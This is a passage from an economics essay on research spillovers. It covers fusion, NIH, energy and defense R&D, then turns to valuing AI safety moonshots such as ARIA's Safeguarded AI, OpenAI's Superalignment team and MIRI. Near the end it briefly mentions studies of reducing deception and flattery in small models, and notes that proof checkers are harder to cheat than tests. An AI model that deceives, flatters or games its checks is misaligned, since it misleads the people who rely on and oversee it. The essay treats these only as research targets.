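The assessment's best evidence of spillovers comes from patents. The researchers found 33 groups of related patents connected with F4E since 2008. Many came from organizations outside the EU that had cited F4E's publications, so outsiders were using knowledge they hadn't paid for. Thirty-three is a small number for an agency that has invested more than €7 billion, though patents capture only part of what outsiders learn.

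F4E's own rules may be one reason for the small number. ITER's agreements restrict who can own inventions made under its contracts, and suppliers told the researchers that this discouraged them. F4E also had only one technology transfer officer, while CERN had 25. More than half of F4E's contract payments went to buildings, infrastructure and power supplies, which involved less innovation than components such as magnets.

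### Valuing fusion before it works

The draft questionnaire came from *Estimating Spillover Benefits and Social Rate of Return of Fusion Research, Development* (Gnansounou and Bednyagin, 2007), a study for the European Fusion Development Agreement, which coordinated Europe's fusion laboratories. Gnansounou and Bednyagin wanted to include spillovers in the case for fusion when a fusion power plant was still decades away.

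Gnansounou and Bednyagin distinguished several kinds of spillover. Other researchers can use fusion's published results, companies can sell its technology for other purposes, and suppliers can improve products that they also sell elsewhere. If fusion power eventually becomes cheap, consumers will gain as well. The list is sensible, but valuing the items is much harder. They suggested valuing knowledge at past research spending, reduced over time as the knowledge becomes outdated. Like the estimate of what NASA's patent waivers were worth, this treats a cost as a benefit.

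Their numerical example concerns a different question, which is whether to build one demonstration power plant after ITER or two at the same time. They assumed that ITER had a 95% chance of success. A single demonstration plant would then have a 65% chance, and if it failed, a later attempt would have an 85% chance. The overall probability of success is:

0.95 × 0.65 + 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.90

With two plants of different designs, the chance of success at the first attempt rises to 80%, but the overall chance of success rises only to 92%. The expected value of the program, in today's money, rises from €74 billion to €136 billion, so most of the gain comes from timing. Success at the first attempt brings commercial plants forward by years.

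These values depend on assumptions about the second half of the century. Gnansounou and Bednyagin assumed that electricity would sell for 8 euro cents per kilowatt-hour and discounted future money at 4.5% a year. In the more favorable of their two forecasts, the cost of fusion power falls from 7.4 cents at first to 4.3 cents by the end of the century. The annex assigns this forecast to the single plant, apparently by mistake, since it belongs with the more valuable case. If electricity sold for 5 cents instead, the average fusion plant would lose money until the 2080s in either forecast.

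In 2007, ITER was due to begin operating in 2016. Experiments are now due to begin in 2034, 18 years later. If commercial fusion plants are delayed by as much, the present value of their profits falls by about 55% at a 4.5% discount rate.

More importantly, the €74 billion and €136 billion aren't estimates of spillovers. The model has a place for spillover benefits, but the published list of assumptions gives no value for them. The list covers the cost of the research and the cost, number and output of the power plants, so the results seem to come from selling electricity, which is the purpose of fusion research. *Spillover Benefits of Fusion Energy Programme* (Bednyagin and Gnansounou, 2007), a conference paper not reviewed by a journal, likewise ends with recommendations for how to build a model of spillovers.

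Gnansounou and Bednyagin still concluded that the benefits overlooked by conventional models "largely offset the incurred costs", especially if one includes industrial uses of plasma. They had estimated those costs at up to €50 billion of public money in the richer countries. In the same chapter, they wrote that a more precise monetary estimate of the spillovers did not yet appear plausible. Their examples of industrial plasmas include fluorescent lamps and chip manufacturing, neither of which began with fusion research. Whether spillovers have already repaid the cost of fusion research is undecided, and this study gives little reason to believe they have.

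## Would ordinary research funding have yielded more?

Almost any large research budget produces something useful that nobody planned, so byproducts count in favor of a grand program only if they are worth more than what other research would have produced with the same money. Dyevre (2024) mentions one much-praised example, indoor farms that build on NASA's methods for growing plants in space, and notes that many people see such cases as cherry-picked. More examples won't persuade these skeptics, but an estimate of what the money would have produced elsewhere might.

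Economists now have fairly good estimates of the returns to several kinds of public research. Civilian research seems to have very high returns, but none of the studies compares it directly with a moonshot, and the best estimate for the whole United States relies heavily on NASA.

### Medical grants and company patents

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) estimated how many patents drug and biotechnology companies obtain because of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Simply comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones could mislead, because the NIH may send its money where discoveries are already likely.

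Azoulay and colleagues used the NIH's award rules to compare what companies later patented in fields that had good or bad luck with funding. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each institute within the NIH funds the best-ranked ones until its money runs out. An application just above the cutoff is about as good as one just below it. Suppose ten applications near the cancer institute's cutoff concern signaling between cells. On average, five would win. If seven land above the cutoff, that field gets two extra grants by luck, worth about $3.2 million at the average grant size.

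Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more company patents. They counted all company patents in related areas, so the figure allows for crowding out, which happens when companies drop research because the government is paying for it. If companies had cut their own work by as much as the NIH added, the increase would have been zero. About half the patents that built on NIH research concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for.

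The estimate of 2.7 patents is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about zero to 5.3. A comparison that doesn't rely on luck gives 3.2 with a much smaller margin, so the effect is probably real. But the NIH may have chosen promising fields in ways this comparison missed.

### Energy grants to small companies

*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studied the Department of Energy's grants to small companies, which came from the same federal program as SDI's small-business contracts. Some states automatically add money when a local company wins a grant. Two technologies with equal federal support can therefore receive different totals only because one has its grant winners in states that add more.

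For every patent the winners produced, other inventors who benefited from the work produced three more. About 60% of these spillovers stayed in the United States. Many were in quite different technologies from those the department meant to support.

The number depends on what counts as a related patent. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which uses an earlier draft of the study, gives 0.5 extra patents for each winner's patent under a strict definition and 2.5 under a loose one. It also shows some crowding out. Inventors in the winners' states patented more, but those in other states produced roughly 0.6 to 0.8 fewer patents in the subsidized technologies for each one a winner produced. Counting only the winners' states would therefore exaggerate the benefit to the country.

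These results may be a fair guide to what SDI's small-business contracts did for outsiders. But those contracts were less than 1% of SDI's spending, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the program.

### Does defense research displace private research?

Government research can also encourage companies to spend more of their own money on research, an effect called crowding in. A company that has built a laboratory for a military contract, for example, may find it cheaper to start a civilian project there.

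Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen looked for this effect in industries across the mostly rich countries of the OECD and in French companies. Governments set defense budgets largely for military and political reasons, so when a defense research budget rises, industries that usually do military work, such as aerospace, get more money whether or not their commercial prospects have improved. The three economists used these increases to test whether the funding caused the effect or only coincided with it.

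One study found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%. If an industry receives $100 million from the government and spends $300 million itself, an extra $10 million of public money would bring in another $15 million to $18 million of private money. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

This is good evidence that military programs don't simply replace private research, but weaker evidence of civilian benefits, because research spending is only a cost until it produces something useful. *Economic Measures of the Returns to Federal Research and Development*, an older survey by Reiss, cites evidence that companies do some research to win federal contracts. A company that spends $5 million preparing to bid for a fighter's radar has increased private research, but civilians may get nothing from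 it. However, Moretti and his colleagues also found productivity gains, which this kind of spending wouldn't explain.

### The return on civilian research

In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, last revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to measure the benefit of government R&D to the whole American economy. They used budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find the reason for each of 257 large changes in five agencies' research budgets between 1947 and 2019. They set aside 46 that were responses to the state of the economy, such as the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as reaching the Moon or reducing cancer deaths.

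They then followed productivity for 15 years after each change. Productivity changed little for several years after an increase in civilian research. By the end of the period, a budget increase large enough to raise the government's accumulated research by 1% had raised business productivity by about 0.2%. Some of this gain came from roads, schools and other public works that states and cities built in the same years. Without those public works, the effect was about 0.11%.

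Accumulated government research is worth about 6% of annual output, so 1% more of it costs about 0.06% of a year's output. A gain of 0.11% every year for that cost is a return of roughly 180% a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens's own estimates run from 140% to 210%, and their preferred one is 171%. Research goes out of date, by about 16% a year on their figures, so somebody has to keep paying to maintain it. With that upkeep and a 7% discount rate, each dollar spent yields:

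1.71 ÷ (0.07 + 0.16) ≈ $7.40

This is close to the Midwest Research Institute's estimate of seven dollars for every dollar spent, but the methods were so different that the agreement is probably a coincidence. Fieldhouse and Mertens's figure also depends on their methods. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave a range of 150% to 300%.

The estimates for defense research range from negative to positive, with margins of error too wide to support any conclusion. About five years after an increase in defense research, private research had risen by up to 85 cents for each added dollar, as Moretti's results would suggest, but it later fell below where it would otherwise have been. Defense research may still have civilian benefits that take longer than 15 years to appear.

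The civilian estimate includes NASA, which had the largest budget changes of any civilian agency. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left NASA out, the estimated return fell only from 171% to 160%, but the margin of error widened from 107–222% to 62–401%. When they used only NASA's budget changes, productivity rose about as much as in their main result, though later. An advocate of space spending could fairly cite this. But the 171% figure cannot be used to show that ordinary research would have done better than Apollo, because Apollo is a large part of the evidence for that figure.

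The NASA result is hard to reconcile with Kantor and Whalley, who found no local gain in productivity. Both could be right if NASA's research helped every part of the country equally. But Fieldhouse and Mertens, like Chase, may be crediting NASA with productivity gains after the space race that had another cause. They have 74 years of data and control for many more influences than Chase did, yet their result becomes only marginally significant when they drop the late 1950s and early 1960s. It is safer to claim that civilian research in general yields high returns than that NASA's did, because the medical and energy studies support the general claim with quite different methods.

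### Why the results can't be ranked

It is tempting to turn such studies into a league table. One measure that seems to allow it is the cost of a patent.

| Research | Cost per patent | Patents counted |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1976–1996 | $40 million | NASA's own |
| NIH grants | $3.7 million | Companies' patents in related areas |
| Energy grants to small companies | $0.3–2.3 million | Patents by any American inventor in matching technologies |

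The figure that makes NASA seem far worse than the others comes from Sylvia Kraemer's list, which leaves out everything that other people patented after learning from NASA. Azoulay and colleagues found that patents held by NIH grant recipients accounted for only a small part of the effect of NIH funding. If the same is true of NASA, a count of its own patents misses most of its influence.

How credit is shared matters just as much. A patent that builds on NIH research cites 14 publications on average. $10 million of funding leads to about 2.5 such patents if the research areas behind those publications share the credit, and 18.4 if each area gets full credit. Drug companies also patent almost everything they can, while other industries rely more on secrecy or speed.

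The programs also had different purposes. A heart pump is incidental to NASA's mission, unlike a new drug, which is close to the NIH's. Comparing everything the NIH achieves with NASA's spinoffs alone would leave out NASA's intended achievements, such as the Moon landing.

Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, warns that results from one program may not represent government research in general. Economists can run these tests only where a funding rule creates a fair comparison. The NIH's cutoff creates one, but Congress's choice of Apollo over its alternatives did not.

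### Why a mission might yield less

In 1966 the economic historian Robert Fogel questioned whether the space program could transform the economy as people believed the railroads had. He had already argued that the railroads mattered less than people thought. He estimated that without them, the United States would have lost only a few percent of its output in 1890, because boats and wagons could have carried most of the freight. By the same reasoning, the country could probably manage without NASA's spinoffs.

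Fogel's comparison is a good reason to distrust talk of a new industrial revolution, but it weakens the case for NASA less than it seems to. NASA cost less than 1% of national output even at its peak, so a byproduct half as important as Fogel's railroads would easily have repaid that cost.

Missions may also yield less for more specific reasons. An agency with a deadline tends to combine what people already know, which is how Kantor explains the lack of spillovers from Apollo. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, as much as 66 cents of each extra dollar for defense research went to development, or turning existing knowledge into equipment. Up to 32 cents of each extra dollar for civilian research went to basic research, which more people can use because it isn't tied to one product. Defense equipment may also have to meet requirements that few civilians have, such as surviving a nuclear explosion.

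Secrecy delays the spillovers that remain. Astronomers, for example, had to reinvent the laser guide stars that the military had already developed. But governments can change the rules on secrecy and licensing without giving up the mission. Jaffe and Lerner (2001) found that the American national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, gradually caught up with universities in patents per research dollar after the federal government made it easier to commercialize their inventions. Part of the shortfall therefore seems to come from how a government runs its missions. Patents don't show whether anyone used the inventions, though, so the laboratories may have caught up less in useful inventions than in patents.

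### The case of the Second World War

The best historical evidence for missions is American research during the Second World War. The Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on radar, the mass production of penicillin and other urgent military needs. This work had most of the features that are supposed to limit spillovers, including secrecy, deadlines and a single demanding customer.

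Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, who also worked on the NIH study, traced the patents that came from these contracts. They found that places with more wartime research went on to have more patents, more new high-tech companies and more jobs in those industries until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted toward the fields the office had supported.

Several things could explain why this result differs so much from Kantor and Whalley's. Much of the secrecy ended with the war, when the radar laboratory at MIT published its methods in 28 volumes. Large Cold War military budgets also continued to fund some of the same places. And some of the local growth may have come at the expense of other regions, if inventors who moved to Boston would have been just as productive in Cleveland. The shift in national invention suggests that the effect went beyond relocation, but it doesn't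 show how much the country gained in total.

The war does show that a mission can have large and lasting effects on civilian technology. Missions can provide a buyer for things that are still too expensive for anyone else, as Apollo did for chips. They can also force researchers to face problems they might have avoided, such as handling shadows in DARPA's work on robot vehicles. An ordinary grant rarely does either. Both advantages are greatest when the mission's needs resemble those of later civilian customers, as they did for penicillin but much less so for a device to shoot down missiles.

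### Where would the money have gone?

The comparison so far depends on the assumption that a canceled program's budget would go to other research. Defenders of missions reply that it often wouldn't, because voters and politicians will pay for a race to the Moon but not for an equally large increase in university grants.

There is some evidence that the money spent on grand programs would not otherwise have gone to ordinary research. Congress doesn't set aside a fixed sum for research and let the agencies divide it. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute much of the fall in federal research spending since the late 1960s to cuts at NASA and the Defense Department after the Moon landing and the deployment of the country's main nuclear forces. If other agencies had received that money, total spending would not have fallen so far. Increases in defense research also generally took little from civilian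 agencies.

The pattern varies, however. Strategic Computing gave way to another computing program, and SDI's successor continued to work on missile defense. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) found that when Congress has cut deficits in recent decades, it has made most of its research cuts in defense and has largely spared civilian research or even increased it. This shows that civilian research can keep or gain funding when military programs shrink, though not that money moved from one to the other.

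Money that doesn't go to research still has value. Suppose a $1 billion program has byproducts worth $600 million, and the same money spent on other research would have produced $3 billion of benefits. Suppose also that the government returns any money it doesn't spend on research to taxpayers, who value it dollar for dollar.

| Share of the budget that would go to other research | Value of the alternative | What the mission itself must be worth |
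|---|---|---|
| All of it | $3.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| One fifth | $1.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| None | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion |

The political argument can make a program much easier to justify. In this example, though, the byproducts alone would not justify the program even if none of the money would otherwise have gone to research, so the mission itself must have some value.

The argument also depends on who is deciding. A member of Congress who can only vote for or against a program has to guess where the money would otherwise go, but a foundation or an agency head with a flexible budget can give it to other researchers, so the argument doesn't help them justify a mission.

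If Congress does not fund one popular mission, it may fund another. It has funded research on cancer and heart disease as well as rockets. Anyone who argues that only the Moon could have attracted the money needs to explain why medical research could not have attracted more of it.

More research funding takes years to increase the number of scientists. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the number of researchers rose three to eight years after an increase in civilian research budgets, and that the number of new science and engineering doctorates peaked after about ten years. A program that has to hire thousands of engineers in its first two years will take many of them from other work. Their former employers lose that work even if Congress would never have spent the money on anything else.

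## How should byproducts count when valuing an AI safety moonshot?

A funder should add a program's expected byproducts to the expected value of its goal, but the byproducts will rarely determine whether an AI safety moonshot is worth funding. Such a moonshot pursues one ambitious way of making very capable AI systems safe, on a scale large for its field. Three recent programs fit this description, and people involved in each have pointed to benefits that don't depend on reaching its goal.

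### Three programs and their claims

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has backed a program called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. David Dalrymple, its first director, wanted to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within limits mathematically proven to be safe enough. To put an AI in charge of a power grid, for example, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and define what counts as dangerous. Another AI would search for a proof that the chance of danger stays below an agreed level, and a small, trusted program would check it.

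In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) hoped to persuade scientists that the program's approach could make advanced AI safe in under 15 years, with "economic dividends along the way". He wanted those dividends to exceed 5% of what unconstrained AI could be worth, and he expected the program to be valuable if any one of its three planned demonstrations succeeded. Both claims are forecasts, and the 5% figure would be hard to check because nobody could observe what unconstrained AI would have been worth.

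In November 2025 ARIA dropped the £18 million part of the program that would have trained specialized AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for would probably arrive soon "by default". He applied the additionality test to his own program before spending the money.

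ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs, and Nora Ammann later took over as director. The program now concentrates on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027. Since September 2026, the agency has been taking proposals from teams that want to build critical software with machine-checked proofs, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In the 2026 edition of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann forecasts that if the program succeeds, other people will build its most important applications after it ends. Her forecast, like DARPA's 1983 forecast of "nonmilitary spin-offs", includes no number or date.

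The change of plan also made secure software a main goal, when it had been at most a byproduct of the gatekeeper that ARIA described in 2024. Anyone who evaluates the program in 2028 will have to say which plan they are judging it against.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving it within four years for systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have many copies of it do most of the work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. A footnote in the announcement forecast byproducts, expressing the hope that even if the team failed, its findings would help others "plan appropriately".

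The team never got close to its 20%, according to half a dozen anonymous sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). In May 2024 both of its leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

It did produce an influential line of research, weak-to-strong generalization. People may be unable to check the work of an AI much smarter than they are, so the researchers used a small model in place of people and trained a larger model on the small model's answers, which were often wrong. Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the larger one could reach 80% if trained on correct answers. If the larger model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's answers, it has recovered three quarters of the gap.

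*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023) presented its work to other researchers as "a new research direction", which is a description rather than a forecast. Later work supports that description. The bibliography of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists more than a dozen follow-up papers, including one that applied the idea to computer vision within about two months. But the team already planned to study how models generalize from imperfect supervision, so this research is partial progress toward its goal, not a spinoff.

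The team's former members are a clearer byproduct. Fortune (2024) names Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both worked on the weak-to-strong paper, among the researchers who left OpenAI that year. Kirchner now does alignment research at Anthropic, a rival. Nobody knows how much his time at OpenAI improved his later work. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI also announced $10 million for outside researchers, but that money is a cost of the program, and only the research it funded could be a benefit.

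The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, took a more theoretical approach. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. One of its results is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI hoped that this theory would eventually help people design safe AI.

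MIRI (2024) says it began retreating from alignment research in late 2020. It turned to public communication and policy in 2023, after becoming pessimistic that anyone would solve the problem in time. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) described only two teams, communications and governance. Its fundraiser that month raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a goal of $6 million.

An employee giving a personal opinion said in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that many of the agent foundations team's ideas had become "foundational to discussions of agency" in AI. This claimed byproduct may well pass the additionality test, since few other people were working on these questions, but the claim gives no indication of what the ideas are worth. Influencing how researchers talk about agents also does not by itself make an AI system safer.

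### The case for backing unlikely successes

In "Hits-based Giving" (2016), Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy argued that a few enormous successes may account for most of the good a funder does. He was willing to support projects with more than a 90% chance of failure if success would be valuable enough. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped bring about the Green Revolution in crop yields.

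Suppose a funder backs 20 programs at $50 million each, and each has a 5% chance of producing $5 billion of benefits. The funder spends $1 billion and gets one success on average, so the portfolio's expected benefits are five times its cost. There is still a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 fail. Condemning such a funder for one failed program would be a mistake, and so would demanding that each failure repay its cost in some other way.

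Byproducts therefore play only a small part in Karnofsky's argument. A funder who relied on them to choose programs might choose worse ones, because a project that attempts something nobody knows how to do is less likely to leave behind a finished tool than a cautious project is.

It is hard to find programs that really have a 5% chance of success. The Green Revolution shows that large successes happen, but Karnofsky chose it knowing how it had turned out, as NASA does when it chooses spinoffs for its magazine. A funder can't use the Green Revolution to judge whether a new proposal's chance of success is 5% or 0.05%.

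### A worked example

Consider a hypothetical program that costs $50 million and claims byproducts worth $30 million. Every input in this example is invented except one.

The exception is the Chapman survey of NASA spinoffs, in which about $5.1 billion of roughly $22 billion in sales and savings, or 23%, came from cases that would not have existed without NASA. If the same share holds for the AI safety moonshot, about $7 million of the claimed $30 million in byproducts would not have existed without it. Nobody has collected such evidence for AI safety research, so the Chapman share is only a rough substitute.

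The byproducts also have to arrive in time to make a difference. If the chance of that is 50%, their expected value falls to $3.5 million.

Whalley advised judging Apollo by the worth of the Moon landing itself, and the next step here is to value the program's goal in the same way. Suppose success would be worth $5 billion. If the program has a 2% chance of succeeding, the goal adds $100 million and the total is $103.5 million, about twice the cost. If the chance is only 0.05%, the goal adds $2.5 million and the total is $6 million, far less than the cost. Counting the full $30 million in byproducts would raise the totals to $130 million and $32.5 million, but neither decision would change.

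Byproducts matter only when the value of the goal falls just short of the cost. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which the program is worth $50 million.

| How much of the byproduct claim the funder accepts | Value of byproducts | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| None of it | $0 | 1.00% |
| The additional part, with an even chance of arriving in time | $3.5 million | 0.93% |
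| The additional part, certain to arrive in time | $7 million | 0.86% |
| All of it, with an even chance of arriving in time | $15 million | 0.70% |
| All of it, certain to arrive in time | $30 million | 0.40% |

Byproducts worth $3.5 million change the funding decision only if the chance of success is between 0.93% and 1%. Nobody can estimate the prospects of an untried research program that precisely. If a funder accepts the full value claimed for the byproducts, the range widens to between 0.4% and 1%, so an advocate for a program with a doubtful goal has good reason to exaggerate them. The range narrows as the goal becomes more valuable. If success were worth $50 billion, byproducts worth $3.5 million would change the decision only between 0.093% and 0.1%.

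The example has so far assumed that the next best use of the $50 million is worth exactly $50 million. If ordinary safety research would return $3 for every dollar, the program would have to be worth $150 million, and even a 2% chance of success would no longer be enough. The funder would need a 3% chance, or 2.93% counting the byproducts.

### Will the byproducts arrive in time?

Many of the best-known byproducts of the older programs took ten to twenty years or more to become useful. A vehicle first finished the Grand Challenge about 20 years after Navlab began, and extreme-ultraviolet lithography reached large-scale chip production about 18 years after its prototype.

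AI safety research may have much less time, because AI systems might soon do the same research themselves. "Research acceleration" (September 2026) gives March 2028 as OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, though OpenAI benefits if investors believe it. In a June 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI research could be automated well before then.

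Suppose a program starts in 2027 and its byproducts take ten to twenty years, so they are ready between 2037 and 2047. If AI systems can do the research in 2028, they could produce the same tools years earlier, and the program's version would add almost nothing. If AI systems can't do it until 2050, the program makes the tools available 3 to 13 years sooner. At a 5% discount rate, the program's contribution under the acceleration formula is then between 14% and 47% of the tools' gross value.

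A funder who weights the early and late dates equally gets the even chance used in the worked example. This is generous to the program because it counts byproducts that arrive in time at full value, when even on the late date the program would only make them available somewhat sooner.

But software and research papers can spread much faster than rockets or lithography machines. Weak-to-strong generalization reached computer vision in about two months and became a test for automated researchers in a little over two years. If a program starting in 2027 produced byproducts in two years, they would still miss OpenAI's target date but arrive 21 years before 2050.

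That test is also some of the best evidence on how soon AI could take over such work. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days improving existing weak-to-strong methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a small model and a larger one. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics, but only 47% on coding. When Anthropic tried the method on a much larger model with the systems it uses for its products, it found no statistically significant improvement.

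Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception and flattery. They paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same kinds of problems. Claude's best methods did better on average than the researchers' ideas, and Claude cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers. Giving Claude the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve its results.

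The comparison favored Claude, which could test and revise its methods for up to 48 hours, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. All the problems also came with ready-made tests, which most alignment problems lack. Still, if the result holds more widely, a program that trains people to solve well-measured problems is teaching a skill that may soon lose much of its value. Skill in designing the tests should stay valuable for longer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on it.

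Some byproducts become more useful as AI improves. ARIA is designing its proof tools for large numbers of AI agents, so the tools may be worth more after research is automated than before. A funder should ask whether future AI would replace a byproduct or use it. Even a tool that future AI would use may not require the program, since capable AI systems might build their own.

The deadline applies to the goal as well, so the 2% in the worked example has to be the chance of succeeding *in time*. Otherwise, the funder will hold only the byproducts to the deadline and overvalue the goal. Concern about time has already changed two of the three programs. Dalrymple said that ARIA needed to make an impact sooner, which was one reason for turning to cybersecurity, and MIRI stopped expecting a technical solution to arrive in time.

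If advanced AI arrived late, a moonshot's byproducts would have more time to prove useful, but ordinary safety research would also have more time to produce its own. A funder who forecasts a late arrival therefore has to count the extra time for both.

### Where the analogy fails

AI safety programs are tiny compared with older technology programs. About 400,000 people worked on Apollo, while about 25 were left on the Superalignment team when OpenAI disbanded it. A program that small can't create a market for a new component, as Apollo did for chips. But its byproducts also have much less cost to offset, and small projects can have large spillovers for their cost, as the Department of Energy's grants to small companies did. We should therefore expect smaller byproducts in total, but not necessarily per dollar.

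Safety researchers also publish more than weapons researchers. Anthropic released the code and data for its weak-to-strong study, and ARIA makes its tools open-source by default, whereas astronomers waited years for the military's work on adaptive optics. This openness should make spillovers faster, but it won't make them valuable. The Fifth Generation project gave away software that few people wanted. Not all safety research is open, though. ARIA had expected to keep much of its machine learning research private before it dropped that part of the program.

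Safety research produces reduced risk, which doesn't appear in anyone's sales, and this is the difference that matters most for the worked example. A method that helps prevent a disaster may never earn any money, but a funder can still put a value on it. If findings from a failed program raise another program's chance of achieving the same $5 billion success by 0.1 percentage points, they are worth $5 million, more than all the byproducts that remained after the two reductions. If they raise it by one percentage point, they are worth $50 million and repay the whole cost.

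A funder's decision could therefore depend on byproducts of this kind, so an advocate should concentrate on them rather than on commercial products. The advocate would need to show that another program used the findings, did better as a result, and would not soon have found the same things itself. There is no such evidence yet for weak-to-strong generalization, which has led to many papers but has not been shown to make a widely used AI system safer. The funder also has to avoid counting the benefit twice, as a byproduct of the first program and as part of the second program's success.

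Some byproducts of safety research may increase the danger by making AI more capable. Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. This technique helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract a huge audience. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use ARIA's tools to improve their models' formal reasoning, and calls this a "win-win" because better models would also make the tools more valuable. He points out that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, which is an advantage for safety.

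Even so, a small increase in risk could outweigh the benefits. In the worked example, lowering the chance of a $5 billion success by 0.07 percentage points would cancel the $3.5 million of byproducts. The tests cover this, because additionality applies to harm as well as benefit. If companies would have built similar tools a year later, the program is responsible only for speeding them up by a year.

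Finally, the historical evidence comes from only five cases, all famous. NASA is known for its successes and the Fifth Generation project for its disappointments, so it isn't clear whether the sample makes byproducts look better or worse than they usually are. A larger sample would include obscure programs, especially ones with budgets closer to ARIA's. The tests don't depend on the sample, but the 23% share and the delay of ten to twenty years do. A funder who distrusts both numbers can use the last row of the table, which doesn't rely on them.
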